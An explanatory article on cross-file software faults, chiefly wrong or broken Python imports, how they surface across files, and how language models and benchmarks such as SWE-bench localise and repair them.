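# Finding and Repairing Cross-File Software Faults with Language Models

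## What is a cross-file fault?

A cross-file fault is a mistake in a program's source code that involves more than one file. The mistake may cause a failure in a different file, it may be recognisable only after reading a second file, or its repair may require changes to several files. A typical example is a wrong import statement, the line that lets one file use code from another. These faults are difficult for language models, the AI systems that now write and repair much new software, because a model can reason only about the text it has read, and a large program often has more text than a model can read at once.

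### Files, modules and imports

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which holds the project's folders and files and a record of every change to them. Repositories can be large. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew repair tasks from 12 popular Python projects, and the code behind an average task had 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.

Code spread over that many files needs a way to refer to code in other files. Python does this with modules. The Python documentation's *Modules* page defines a module as a file of definitions and statements. In its example, the file `fibo.py` is the module `fibo`, which holds two functions, or named pieces of code that other code can run. `fib(n)` prints the Fibonacci numbers below n on the screen and returns nothing, while `fib2(n)` returns them as a list that the rest of the program can use.

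Another file can access these functions with an import statement. After `import fibo`, it can run `fibo.fib(1000)`. After `from fibo import fib`, it can run `fib(1000)` directly, and `from fibo import fib as fibonacci` gives the function a new name in the importing file. If the name being imported from `fibo.py` isn't defined there, Python raises an ImportError.

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. Developers usually store tests in the repository and rerun them after a change, so a failing test is often the first sign that something has broken.

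### Fault and failure

People say "bug" both for the bad line of code and for the crash it leads to. Reliability engineers distinguish the two, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is a bad state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, and many errors never affect anything a user can see.

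In a repository, the fault is the incorrect code that has to be changed, and the failure is the visible symptom, such as an error message, a build that stops halfway, or a wrong figure on an invoice.

Debugging starts from a failure and has to work back to the fault. Fault localisation is the search for the files, functions or lines that must change, and repair is the work of changing them. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) cites research that puts localisation at more than half of all debugging time. The search typically starts from a failing test or a user's written report, either of which may point to the wrong part of the code.

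### Three things "cross-file" can mean

The word covers three separate properties, and a fault can have any one of them without the others.

**The failure appears in another file.** Here a function in one file computes an average wrongly, and a second file prints the result:

```
stats.py:    def average(xs): return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)
report.py:   print(average([2, 4]))    # prints 6.0 instead of 3.0
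```

The fault is hard to locate because it is in `stats.py`, but the wrong number appears in the output of `report.py`. Anyone who opens `stats.py` can see the mistake, since an average should divide by the number of items.

*INQUEST* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that Kafka, a system for passing streams of messages between programs, had wrongly marked a disk as offline. The stack trace, a list of the functions running when the failure occurred, pointed to `FileChannelImpl.force` and `FileRecords.flush`. Both functions were working correctly but had encountered a closed file. The developers fixed the fault in `LogManager.scala`, which had allowed Kafka to delete a log while still writing it to disk.

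Bug reports give only a rough idea of how often a failure surfaces away from its fault. Sehgal and colleagues collected 38,001 resolved reports from 27 open-source projects, each containing log messages that the reporter had pasted in. In 49% of them, the text names none of the files that the fix later changed. The share runs from 22% for PDFBox, whose reports usually include a Java stack trace, to 72% for Groovy. It drops if naming a function in the faulty file also counts as a clue. Only 30% of the reports contain a stack trace, so some of the rest may name no file simply because the reporter described the symptom in words. Even then, whoever searches for the fault has no file name in the report that leads straight to it.

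**The faulty line can be judged only by reading another file.** Take two lines from a file that uses the Fibonacci module:

```
tools.py:    from fibo import fib3
tools.py:    print(fib3(100))
```

The lines are grammatical and consistent with each other, and `fib3` is a believable name in a module that also has `fib` and `fib2`. Someone who can only read `tools.py` can't be sure there is a fault, because only `fibo.py` shows that `fib3` isn't defined. Running the code reveals it in a second, because Python stops at the first line of `tools.py`, where the fault is, and reports that it cannot import the name.

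**The fix must change several files.** Suppose a shop's software saves prices in one file and loads them in another:

```
save.py:     f.write(str(round(price)))    # 9.99 becomes 10
load.py:     price = int(f.read())         # accepts whole numbers only
```

Both files have to be repaired together. Repairing only `save.py` makes things worse, because `load.py` then crashes on "9.99", and repairing only `load.py` leaves the prices rounded.

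Fixes of this sort are a sizable minority. In Sehgal and colleagues' collection, the median fix changed one source file outside the tests, but 5% of fixes changed eight or more, assuming the files are counted the same way. Fixes in SWE-bench changed 1.7 files on average and 31 at most. These counts probably overstate how many files had to change because, as Sehgal and colleagues point out, developers also use a fix to harden other files against a repeat of the problem or to tidy code in passing.

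### One wrong line, three files

An import error can combine the first two properties and still need only a one-line repair. Suppose `tools.py` offers the Fibonacci function to the rest of a program under a friendlier name, and `totals.py` adds the numbers up:

```
tools.py:    from fibo import fib as series

totals.py:   from tools import series
totals.py:   print(sum(series(100)))
```

The import succeeds. When `totals.py` runs, `fib` prints its numbers but returns nothing, so `sum` has nothing to add. Python stops with an error at the last line of `totals.py`, and the stack trace does not mention `tools.py`. The import line in `tools.py` is legal, so to see that it brings in the wrong function, a programmer has to read `fibo.py` and notice that `fib` prints while `fib2` returns a list. The repair adds one character, changing `fib` to `fib2`.

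The failure is in `totals.py`, the evidence is in `fibo.py`, the fault is in `tools.py`, and only `tools.py` has to change. A benchmark that classifies bugs by the number of files in the fix would count this as a single-file bug.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a similar Java case in *RepoDebug*, a collection of deliberately broken code. They replaced the class name in one import line with that of another class from the same package, and they note that such a line can affect several files. Someone reading only the importing file might still suspect a fault if the code further down still used the old name.

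### Who decides where the fault is?

Changing `tools.py` is the natural repair in the Fibonacci example, but other patches (lists of lines to remove and add) would also stop the crash. A programmer could make `totals.py` import `fib2` directly from `fibo.py`, or rewrite `fib` so that it returns a list as well as printing. Each of these three patches changes only one file, and a different one in each case. Which file was at fault depends on what the developers meant each piece of code to do, which is why the word "adjudged" matters in the definition by Avizienis and colleagues.

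Researchers determine where a fault is from the patch the project's own developers wrote to fix it, usually called the reference patch. The files it changes are the gold files. A localiser, meaning any system that does fault localisation, gets credit for naming them.

This convention makes it possible to score thousands of cases without a human judge, but it can mislabel the fault's location. Sehgal and colleagues call the list of changed files a proxy for the cause, since it can include files that had nothing wrong with them. The list can also leave out places where a good repair was possible. Shi and colleagues found that a single reference patch does not fully capture the locations that successful repairs use.

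### What a repair task looks like

In a repository-level repair task, a system receives a snapshot of the whole repository from before the fix and an issue report, which is a user's description of a problem. It has to return a patch. The benchmark then applies the patch and runs tests the system was not given, including at least one that fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch.

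SWE-bench established the format with 2,294 such tasks. On average, the issue report is 195 words long, and the reference patch adds or removes about 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000 lines. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an issue may not fully specify the root cause and that the relevant context is often scattered across many files.

Older tasks did not require the model to search a codebase. HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems from 2021, tests whether a model can write a short function from a description, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), traditional repair work relied on bug collections such as Defects4J and QuixBugs, which confined the evaluation to predefined files. Shi and colleagues likewise describe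 early language-model studies in which the researchers supplied the buggy file, or even the buggy stretch of code, and the model only had to rewrite it. A cross-file fault can hardly cause trouble in that setting, because the researchers have already located the code that needs fixing.

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, the best models now score 95% or above on the small problems in HumanEval. Repository-level scores started far lower but rose quickly. The same review reports SWE-bench results of 1.74% for GPT-4 in October 2023 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The test conditions differed, because GPT-4 lacked the search and editing tools that later systems had.

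### Why localisation comes first

A repair stage that never opens the faulty file can fix the fault only through a lucky guess or a workaround somewhere else. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, measured how much seeing the right files helps. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human engineers had checked. The model had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not search for code itself. It resolved 18 tasks (3.6%) with only the issue report, and 281 (56.2%) when it was also given the full text of the gold files.

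The other 219 tasks stayed unsolved even with the right files in the prompt, so finding the right files is necessary for most repairs but far from sufficient. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of localisation, because a model shown no code has to edit lines it cannot see. A fairer baseline might be a model given plausible but wrong files.

The choice of file also affects the finer stages of the search. Localisers commonly narrow down in steps, from files to functions to individual statements. *BLAgent* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the file step from one such system reduced the accuracy of its five best guesses by 94%.

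Many current systems treat localisation as part of the repair rather than as a separate stage. They use an agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search or a test run, and reads the result. Shi and colleagues ran agents with three recent models on SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J, this time with access to the whole repository and no hints about location. The agents opened a gold file in 88.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. These high rates are evidence against a blanket claim that models cannot find the right file. But this measure counts opening one gold file as a success, so for a fault like the rounded prices, an agent that opened only `save.py` would score as well as one that also opened `load.py`.

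## How does a wrong import spread through a codebase?

When one file imports something from another, a third file can import it from the first, and a wrong import spreads the same way. How far it spreads before something fails depends on what the language checks when it processes an import statement.

The examples below use one small program. `tax.py` has functions that add or remove a 20% sales tax. `pricing.py` imports one of them under the name `total`, `invoice.py` uses `total` to calculate what a customer owes, and a test checks the answer.

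```
tax.py:            RATE = 0.2
tax.py:            def gross(amount): return round(amount * (1 + RATE), 2)   # gross(100) is 120.0
tax.py:            def net(amount): return round(amount / (1 + RATE), 2)     # net(100) is 83.33

pricing.py:        from tax import gross as total

invoice.py:        from pricing import total
invoice.py:        def amount_due(prices): return sum(total(p) for p in prices)

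test_invoice.py:   from invoice import amount_due
test_invoice.py:   assert amount_due([100]) == 120
```

The test passes, because an item priced at 100 before tax costs 120 with it.

### What Python does with an import line

When the test runs, the first line of `test_invoice.py` makes Python load `invoice.py`. The first line of `invoice.py` makes it load `pricing.py`, and the only line of `pricing.py` makes it load `tax.py`. Python follows the same four steps for each import. *The import system*, a page in the Python documentation, describes the first three.

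When a file imports `tax`, Python first looks in `sys.modules`, a table of the modules the program has already imported. If `tax` is there, Python uses that copy. A file's code therefore normally runs once per program, no matter how many other files import it.

If `tax` isn't in the table, Python searches its built-in modules, then a set of precompiled modules, and then the import path, a list of folders and zip files. If it doesn't find the module, it raises a ModuleNotFoundError.

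Once it has found the file, Python creates an empty module, enters it in the table and runs the file's top-level code, which is everything outside the function bodies. For `tax.py`, this sets `RATE` and creates the two functions without calculating any tax. The module goes into the table before its code runs so that two files that import each other don't load each other forever. If the code crashes, Python removes that module from the table but keeps any others that loaded successfully.

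Default values for a function's inputs also count as top-level code, which can surprise programmers. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a package, scitex-genai, that used an API key, a kind of password for an online service, as a default value. Python read the key from the computer's settings once, during the import, so later changes to the key had no effect.

In the last step, Python gives the imported function a name. According to the Python documentation's *Simple statements* page, the line `from tax import gross as total` makes Python check whether the loaded module has anything named `gross`. If it doesn't, Python tries to import a submodule with that name, and raises an ImportError if that fails too. If Python finds `gross`, it stores a reference to the function under the name `total` in `pricing.py`.

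Python checks only that an imported name exists, not that its value is a function, let alone the function the rest of the program needs.

After that, `pricing.py` plays no part in the calculation, because `total` in `invoice.py` and `gross` in `tax.py` are the same function. If `gross` crashed while calculating an invoice, the stack trace would go straight from `invoice.py` to `tax.py` and leave out `pricing.py`, the file that connects them.

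### A misspelt name

Suppose a programmer leaves out a letter:

```
pricing.py:   from tax import gros as total
```

Python loads `tax.py` without trouble, finds no `gros` in it, and stops. In shortened form, the error looks like this:

```
test_invoice.py, line 1:   from invoice import amount_due
invoice.py, line 1:        from pricing import total
pricing.py, line 1:        from tax import gros as total
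ImportError: cannot import name 'gros' from 'tax'
```

The last line of code in the trace is the fault, so anyone who can run the program can find this fault by reading the error. A misspelt module name is just as easy to find, because it raises a ModuleNotFoundError at the same place.

One such typo can disable a large part of a test suite. No test can run in `test_invoice.py` or in any other file that imports `invoice.py` or `pricing.py`. Python has removed both modules from its table of loaded modules, so each new import runs `pricing.py` again and fails again. A large project could report hundreds of failures whose traces all end at the same line.

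The exception is code that catches the error. Programmers often wrap an import in a guard when the program can do without the package:

```
pricing.py:   try:
pricing.py:       from tax import gros as total
pricing.py:   except ImportError:
pricing.py:       total = float      # no tax module installed: charge the plain price
```

Here Python raises the ImportError and the guard discards it. The program runs, `total(100)` gives 100.0, and the test fails because the amount is wrong, with no mention of an import. Developers also often add guards to fix bugs, as they did for 47 of the 114 optional-package bugs that Chen and Li collected.

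### A real name, but the wrong one

Now suppose the programmer picks the other function:

```
pricing.py:   from tax import net as total
```

`net` exists, so every import succeeds. The invoice comes to 83.33 and the test fails:

```
test_invoice.py, line 2:   assert amount_due([100]) == 120
AssertionError
```

By the time the test compares the two numbers, every function it called has returned, so the trace contains only the test. To reach the fault, which is two files away, a programmer has to open `invoice.py`, see that the sum is right, follow `total` back to `pricing.py`, and then open `tax.py` to find out what `net` does. Some test tools print the result, 83.33, which a person who knows the tax rate might recognise as 100 divided by 1.2. The import line runs in every test that loads `pricing.py`, whether the test passes or fails, so tools that rank code by which tests run it have little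 evidence that the line is at fault.

This assumes a test that checks the exact amount. If the test only checked that the invoice was above zero, it would pass, and the shop would undercharge customers until somebody looked at the accounts.

The program fails sooner when the wrong name refers to a different kind of value. With `from tax import RATE as total`, the imports still succeed, but Python raises a TypeError when `invoice.py` calls the number 0.2 as if it were a function. The error appears one file away from the fault. The more closely the wrong value resembles the right one, the further the program runs before it fails.

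Python can also load the wrong module. It takes the first match on the import path, so a second `tax.py` in an earlier folder hides the intended one, which programmers call shadowing. If the other file has no `gross`, Python raises an ImportError at `pricing.py`, even though the line there is correct. The error message includes the path of the file that Python loaded, which usually reveals the mistake. If the other file does have a `gross`, perhaps with last year's tax rate, the program runs without an error but calculates the wrong amounts.

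### A function renamed in one file

Next, a programmer finds the name `gross` vague and changes it to `add_tax` in `tax.py`, but forgets to update `pricing.py`. The test now stops with an ImportError at the first line of `pricing.py`, because `tax` no longer defines `gross`.

The trace looks the same as it did for the typo, but this time the programmer edited `tax.py`, and `pricing.py` hasn't changed since it last worked. One reasonable repair is to import `add_tax` in `pricing.py`, which suits a small program with one owner. The other is to keep the old name working by adding the line `gross = add_tax` to `tax.py`. This is better if `tax.py` belongs to a library, because other people's programs may still use the old name. As in the Fibonacci example, the gold file would depend on which repair the developers chose.

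It is easy to find one broken importer here, but harder to find them all. If `receipts.py` also imports `gross`, the invoice test won't catch the error because it never loads that file. A program that loads both files stops at the first ImportError, so the second appears only after someone fixes the first. A text search for `gross` across the repository is quicker, but the one-line repair in `tax.py` makes the search unnecessary.

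### Two files that import each other

Circular imports are harder to read from the error. Suppose a programmer stores the number of decimal places in `pricing.py` and makes `tax.py` import it:

```
tax.py:       from pricing import PLACES
tax.py:       def gross(amount): return round(amount * 1.2, PLACES)

pricing.py:   from tax import gross as total
pricing.py:   PLACES = 2
```

The test makes Python load `pricing.py`. Python adds an empty `pricing` module to its table of loaded modules and runs the file's first line, which imports from `tax.py`. The first line of `tax.py` in turn imports `PLACES` from `pricing`. Python finds `pricing` in the table and doesn't load it again, but the module is still empty because Python hasn't reached the second line of `pricing.py`, where `PLACES` is defined. The first line of `tax.py` therefore raises an ImportError. In recent versions of Python, the error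 message describes the module as "partially initialized" and gives a circular import as the likely reason. Without that hint the message would be baffling, since `PLACES` is plainly there in `pricing.py`.

The error can appear in either file, depending on which one Python loads first. If another script starts with `import tax`, Python runs `tax.py`, which imports `pricing.py`. The first line of `pricing.py` then fails because `tax.py` has not yet defined `gross`.

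Swapping the two lines of `pricing.py` makes the invoice test pass, because `PLACES` then exists before Python loads `tax.py`. The script that starts with `import tax` still crashes. A project with a circular import can therefore pass every test and fail later, when somebody imports the files in a new order.

A programmer can fix the circular import by moving `PLACES` to a third file that both others import, or by moving one of the imports into a function so that it runs after both files have loaded. Chen and Li studied 945 repairs of circular imports. Developers changed what a file imported or where it imported it from in 464 cases, broke the circle directly in 394, and delayed an import in 76. Only six fixes reordered the imports. The error message shows one place in the circle, but the best place to break it may be elsewhere.

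### Names that pass through several files

`pricing.py` re-exports a function, which means that other files can import the function from `pricing.py` even though it is defined elsewhere. This is common in large Python projects. A package, which is usually a folder of modules, can have a file named `__init__.py` that Python runs when a program imports the package or anything inside it. Developers use this file to gather the package's main functions in one place, so that users don't need to know which file defines each one.

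Re-exporting names in `__init__.py` is convenient, but it can make Python load much of the package when a program imports one small module. Chen and Li describe a case in a package called palace-eval, where `__init__.py` re-exported a name from the program's main module. Python had to load that module before it had finished loading the package, which created a circular import. The developers fixed it by delaying the import until code requested the name.

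Re-exports can also move an import error away from the edited file. Suppose `pricing.py` uses a star import, which copies every public name from a module, and `invoice.py` takes `gross` from there:

```
pricing.py:   from tax import *
invoice.py:   from pricing import gross
```

If a programmer renames `gross` in `tax.py`, the star import in `pricing` still succeeds because it copies whatever names it finds. Python raises the ImportError later, in `invoice.py`, and reports that it cannot import `gross` from `pricing`. Neither the message nor the trace mentions `tax.py`.

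A module can list its public names in a variable called `__all__`, and according to the Python documentation, every name in the list must exist. If `tax.py` has such a list and the programmer forgets to update it, the star import in `pricing.py` fails with an error message that includes the name `tax`. This makes the fault easier to debug because the failure occurs closer to the change than it would without the list.

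### Imports that run late

So far every import has run as soon as Python loads the file. Programmers can also put an import inside a function:

```
pricing.py:   def total(amount):
pricing.py:       from tax import gros
pricing.py:       return gros(amount)
```

Python doesn't run the misspelt import until something calls `total`, so the error appears only then, though the traceback still ends at the faulty line. If the typo were in a refund function that no test covered, the program could run for months before a customer asked for a refund and triggered the error. Imports inside functions are common even in well-tested code. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 17% of the imports in Python's standard library, excluding its tests, are inside functions or methods to delay loading.

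*PEP 810* proposed a built-in way to do the same thing, and the feature arrived with Python 3.15 in October 2026. A programmer writes `lazy` in front of an import at the top of a file, and Python loads the module when the program first uses the name. In one example from the proposal, a program starts with `lazy from json import dumsp`, a misspelling of `dumps`. It prints two progress messages and crashes only when it reaches the line that calls `dumsp`. The error shows both that line and the import, so the programmer doesn't have to search for the cause.

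The same example shows why a suggested correction needs checking. Python suggests `dump`, a real function that writes data to a file, but the programmer wanted `dumps`, which turns data into text. With the suggested spelling, the import would succeed, but the program would crash at the call because `dump` requires a file to write to.

A project can delay imports without changing its source code. The Python documentation page *What's new in Python 3.15* describes a command-line option that makes imports lazy by default, apart from a few kinds such as star imports. With that option on, a program starting without an error is much weaker evidence that its imports work than it was in the past.

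Some programs determine a module's name at run time, for example by reading it from a settings file. If the name is misspelt there, the error occurs at the line that loads the module, even though that line is correct. The error message includes the misspelt name, so a developer can search for it.

Plugins, add-ons that a program finds and loads by itself, can also make it unclear which project should fix a fault. In a case from Chen and Li, one broken third-party plugin stopped the command shell xonsh from looking for the rest. The xonsh developers fixed this in their own project rather than in the plugin, by making xonsh catch the error and carry on.

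### Java and JavaScript check earlier

Java programmers see most import errors before the program starts, because a compiler translates the code first. Oracle's *Packages and Modules*, a chapter of the Java language specification, requires the compiler to report an error if an import names a function that the given class doesn't have, and the build then fails. An old bug report, OpenJDK's *Correct scoping and diagnostics for import declarations*, shows the error message, which gives the file and line number and puts a small arrow under the name that the compiler could not find. The reporter complained that the compiler had caught only two of three faulty imports, so even this check has had gaps.

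Java also limits how far an import can spread. An import applies only to the file that contains it, so `Invoice.java` cannot pick up a name that `Pricing.java` imported. `Pricing.java` has to define a function of its own:

```
Pricing.java:   import static shop.Tax.gross;
Pricing.java:   class Pricing { static double total(double amount) { return gross(amount); } }
```

If a programmer changes only the import to `net`, the second line still refers to `gross`, and the compiler reports the mismatch in the same file. The class swap that Liu and colleagues made in RepoDebug would often cause the same kind of compiler error. Silent errors can still occur in Java when two packages use the same names. If `shop.uk.Tax` and `shop.de.Tax` both define `gross`, the program compiles with either one, and a British customer may pay German tax.

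After the function is renamed, the compiler checks every file in the build and can report all the outdated imports together. Circular imports are not a problem, because the specification allows classes in different files to refer to each other and requires the compiler to process them together.

JavaScript has no compulsory build step, but it still checks a module's imports before running the module. TC39's *ECMAScript Language*, the part of the JavaScript standard that covers modules, divides this process into stages. JavaScript first loads all the files that the program's import lines name. It then links them by matching each imported name to the file that defines it, following re-exports if necessary. If a name has no match, JavaScript raises a SyntaxError before running any of the linked code. A misspelt name in a rarely used part of the program therefore stops it at once, as long as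 the import line is at the top of a file that the program loads.

The standard doesn't specify the wording of the error. A test from WebKit, Safari's browser engine, expects the message "Importing binding name 'x' is not found", which gives the missing name but not the file. Browsers normally show a file and line number next to the message.

Linking also makes circular imports less fragile, because JavaScript can connect two names before either has a value. A JavaScript version of the `PLACES` example would load in either order, since `gross` reads `PLACES` only when called. It would fail only if `tax.js` used `PLACES` while loading.

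| Fault | Python | Java | JavaScript modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name | Error at the import, when that line runs | Error at the import, during the build | Error before the program runs |
| Real but wrong name | None at the import | None if the rest of the file still compiles | None at the import |
| Function renamed, import outdated | Error at the first outdated import that runs | Error at every outdated import in the build | Error before the program runs |
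| Circular import | Error in either file, or none, depending on the order | None | Error only if code uses a value too early |

Running the code usually locates a misspelt or missing name, provided that the line runs and nothing catches the error. After a rename, it identifies the outdated import, but the programmer still has to decide whether to change the import or the definition. For a circular import, it identifies one of the files involved. If the imported name exists but is the wrong one, running the code doesn't locate the fault in any of the three languages, because the import is valid.

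### Checking Python code without running it

Separate checking tools can warn Python programmers of some import errors before a program runs, as Java's compiler does. Chen and Li tested two of these tools on real bugs. After they reduced the bugs to small programs, Pylint reported all 30 circular imports and Pyright reported all 48 missing-module errors. In the original projects, Pylint found only 14 of the 30 circular imports, and Pyright found only 12 of the 21 missing-module errors it could analyse.

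The warnings also tended to remain after the developers had fixed the bug. In the original projects, Pylint's warning disappeared after only four of the 30 repairs, and Pyright's after none. Many repairs leave the circular import or missing package in place and change the point at which the program needs it, for example by delaying the import. A programmer who treats every circular import warning as a fault will spend time on code that works.

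Neither check would detect `net` used in place of `gross`, because both functions exist and both take a number and return a number. To detect this error, a tool would need information that an invoice should include tax.

### How common is each kind?

Chen and Li searched up to three years of changes in 110,165 actively maintained Python projects, filtered the results with a program, and reviewed the remaining 16,673 candidates by hand. They confirmed 1,429 import bugs in 1,302 projects.

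Circular imports made up 66.1% of these. In another 12.4%, Python looked for the wrong module or name, or found one that was not intended. This category is the closest to the misspelt, renamed and shadowed names above. Optional packages that the program treated as compulsory accounted for 8.0%, and other crashes during import for 6.9%.

These percentages cover only bugs that developers committed and later fixed. A misspelt import usually crashes the first time its author runs the file, so most authors probably correct it before committing it. Circular imports are more likely to survive, because they can work in one loading order and fail in another. Misspelt names therefore likely make up a much larger share of all import mistakes than the study suggests.

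Imports of real but wrong names are almost absent from Chen and Li's collection because they looked mainly for problems that appear during the import itself. Of the 1,347 bugs in that group, 97.6% stopped or disrupted the program. Only one bug in the whole collection appeared after the import had finished. A developer who replaced `net` with `gross` might describe the change as "fix invoice total", and a search for import failures would probably miss it. Chen and Li found only two real import bugs in a sample of 2,310 candidates that their filters had rejected, but that check did not cover changes that the first keyword search had missed.

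The study therefore covers import bugs that crash Python programs well, but it provides very little evidence about how often a wrong import goes unnoticed. It also doesn't separate human-written code from code written by language models.

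## Can a model find the fault from one file alone?

As with `fib3`, the importing file alone may not show whether an import is wrong. For some faults, no model can answer reliably from that file, but for many others the file contains a clue or the model learned the missing code during training.

### Two repositories with the same file

Suppose a bakery and a clinic each have a program that contains this file, identical to the last character:

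```
rota.py:    from dates import week_start
rota.py:    print(week_start("2026-12-05"))
```

In the bakery's repository, `dates.py` defines `week_start` and the program works. In the clinic's, that function is called `start_of_week`, so the import in `rota.py` fails, and the developers would fix it by editing that file.

A localiser given only `rota.py` sees the same text for the bakery and the clinic, so it has no basis for answering differently when asked whether the file contains a fault. The file is faulty for the clinic but not for the bakery, so either answer is wrong for one of them.

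Guessing doesn't help. If the localiser flags the import with probability p, it is right about the clinic with probability p and the bakery with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy is one half whatever p is. In practice, most copies of a file probably work. If one copy in a hundred were broken, a localiser that never flagged the import would be right 99% of the time but never find a fault. To catch some fraction of the broken copies, it would have to flag the same fraction of the working ones.

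The argument rests on four premises:

- The file is identical in both repositories.
- The localiser sees nothing else, such as a bug report, an error message or a second file.
- The right answers differ.
- The localiser has to answer yes or no.

Some researchers don't require a yes-or-no answer. The method in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports potential security flaws in a function along with the conditions that would make them real. For `rota.py`, such an answer would be "faulty if `dates.py` has no `week_start`". That statement is true in both repositories, but somebody still has to open `dates.py` to find out whether `rota.py` is faulty.

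Locating a fault is also easier than deciding whether one exists. A model that knows one of the two lines in `rota.py` is wrong would sensibly pick the import. If the file had two imports, the model might again be unable to find the fault from that file alone, since one import might be broken at the bakery and the other at the clinic.

The argument holds for any model, but it doesn't show how many real faults are like this one.

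### Ordinary tools have the same limit

Pyflakes, a program that checks Python code for errors, examines each file separately without running it. According to its documentation, this is a main reason for its speed, but it also means Pyflakes can check fewer things than some slower tools.

TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with added type checking, has a problem more like the one in `rota.py`. A TypeScript file can import a name and then export it again. When a tool translates the file into JavaScript, it must keep the export if the name refers to a function, but remove it if the name refers only to a type, because types don't exist in the translated program. The export line looks the same in both cases, so a tool that translates one file at a time can't tell whether to keep it. TypeScript has a setting that reports an error for such ambiguous code so that the programmer can rewrite it.

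### What a single file can reveal

A forgotten import is easier to find than a wrong one. If `rota.py` called `week_start` without importing or defining it, the mistake would normally be visible from that file alone. Divmod's page on Pyflakes lists forgotten imports and mistyped variable names among the errors the tool reports. A star import can hide such a mistake, because the missing name might come from the imported module.

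Spelling is another clue. A model that flags `from dates import wek_start` as a typo will nearly always be right, although the argument still applies in principle because some repository could define a function called `wek_start`. Spelling doesn't help a model choose between `week_start` and `start_of_week`, which are equally sensible names, or notice an import of `net` where the program needs `gross`.

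Code that looks reasonable can mislead a model. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested models on adapting code to a new setting where parts of it no longer fit. GPT-4o solved 68.7% of the tasks when it wasn't shown those parts, but only 53.2% when it was. The models were also better at fixing self-contained bugs than bugs that arose from the surrounding code.

Running the program can supply the missing fact. An ImportError for `week_start` occurs only at the clinic, so a localiser that reads the error as well as `rota.py` gets different input for each repository. A failing test helps less when the name exists but is the wrong one, as the invoice example showed.

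### What a model remembers

Models learn from large amounts of public code, so a model may be able to identify what a popular library contains without opening it. It can recognise `from json import dumsp` as a mistake because `dumps` appears many times in its training data. It can't check an import from a company's private `dates.py` this way, because that file isn't in the public code it learned from.

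In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested how well models could locate faults from memory, without seeing any code. They gave ten models an issue report and the project's name, and asked for the path of the faulty file. OpenAI's o3 named a gold file in 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and in 70% of those whose reports neither mentioned a file path nor quoted an import. On similar reports from seven other popular Python projects, it scored 47%. The gap suggests that o3 knew the benchmark's projects unusually well, though even 47% is high for a model that was shown none of the files.

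Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found more direct signs of memorization. They showed models each SWE-bench Verified issue piece by piece, without the repository, and human experts checked whether the answers contained details not yet in the prompt. Every model tested recalled such details in more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the actual patch or tests in more than 18%.

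They then gave agents the whole repository but renamed its folders, files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The share of tasks resolved fell from 44.6% to 37.2% for GPT 5.1, from 46.8% to 40.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Being less able to recall memorized code may not explain the whole drop, because changing `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` also removes a description of what the class does.

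To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It resolved 19 of them (17.3%) with the original code and the same number with a disguised version that had new names, reordered code and other changes. This fits the memory explanation, but with so few tasks resolved, the test could easily have missed a modest drop.

After the renaming, the agents still solved most of the tasks they had solved with the original names, because an agent can search for what it doesn't remember. In one task from Django, a popular web framework, an agent took 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to fix the renamed code, and produced the same patch both times.

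### How often is the evidence somewhere else?

Security research gives a rough idea. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reviewed 81 papers on finding security flaws with machine learning. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a function was vulnerable by looking at that function alone.

Risse and his co-authors took 300 functions labelled as vulnerable from three popular datasets, and two researchers spent more than 150 hours checking them. Only 151 were actually vulnerable, and none of those could be judged without information from outside the function. One function, for example, divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. To find out whether that can happen, a reader has to check the code that calls the function.

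Published detectors nevertheless scored well on these datasets. Risse and colleagues got comparable scores from a simple program that only counted how often each word appeared in a function. Detectors may score well because some words are more common in the functions labelled vulnerable, so a high score on a single-function test is weak evidence that the function contained enough information to show whether it was vulnerable.

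Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a lower figure in *Graph Is the Verifier*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 138 vulnerable functions and found that 99 (71.7%) required outside evidence. In 60% of those cases, the evidence was inside a function that the vulnerable one called. The judge had a summary of the known flaw, which may have made some functions look easier to assess than they would be for a detector without one.

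Neither figure applies directly to whole files, because a function and its callers are often in the same file. Also, both studies covered security flaws rather than wrong imports.

Sometimes a model can find the fault once it sees a little more code. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux function that calls another function to get a piece of text and uses the result without checking that it exists. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently judged the code safe when it saw only the calling function. It recognised the flaw once the prompt included the called function, which can return nothing if the computer runs out of memory. A model that had memorised this part of Linux might not have needed the extra code.

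### How much does more context help?

Sepidband and colleagues tested how much a model gains from seeing more than the faulty file. Their comparison of GPT-5-mini with no code and with the gold files was part of a larger April 2026 study of 61 prompt designs, which varied at three levels:

- Files: none, the gold files, the gold files plus files linked to them by imports, or the gold files plus others that a language model judged relevant.
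- Functions and classes: no marking, the ones that the reference patch changed, those plus the functions that call them or that they call, or those plus a model's suggestions.
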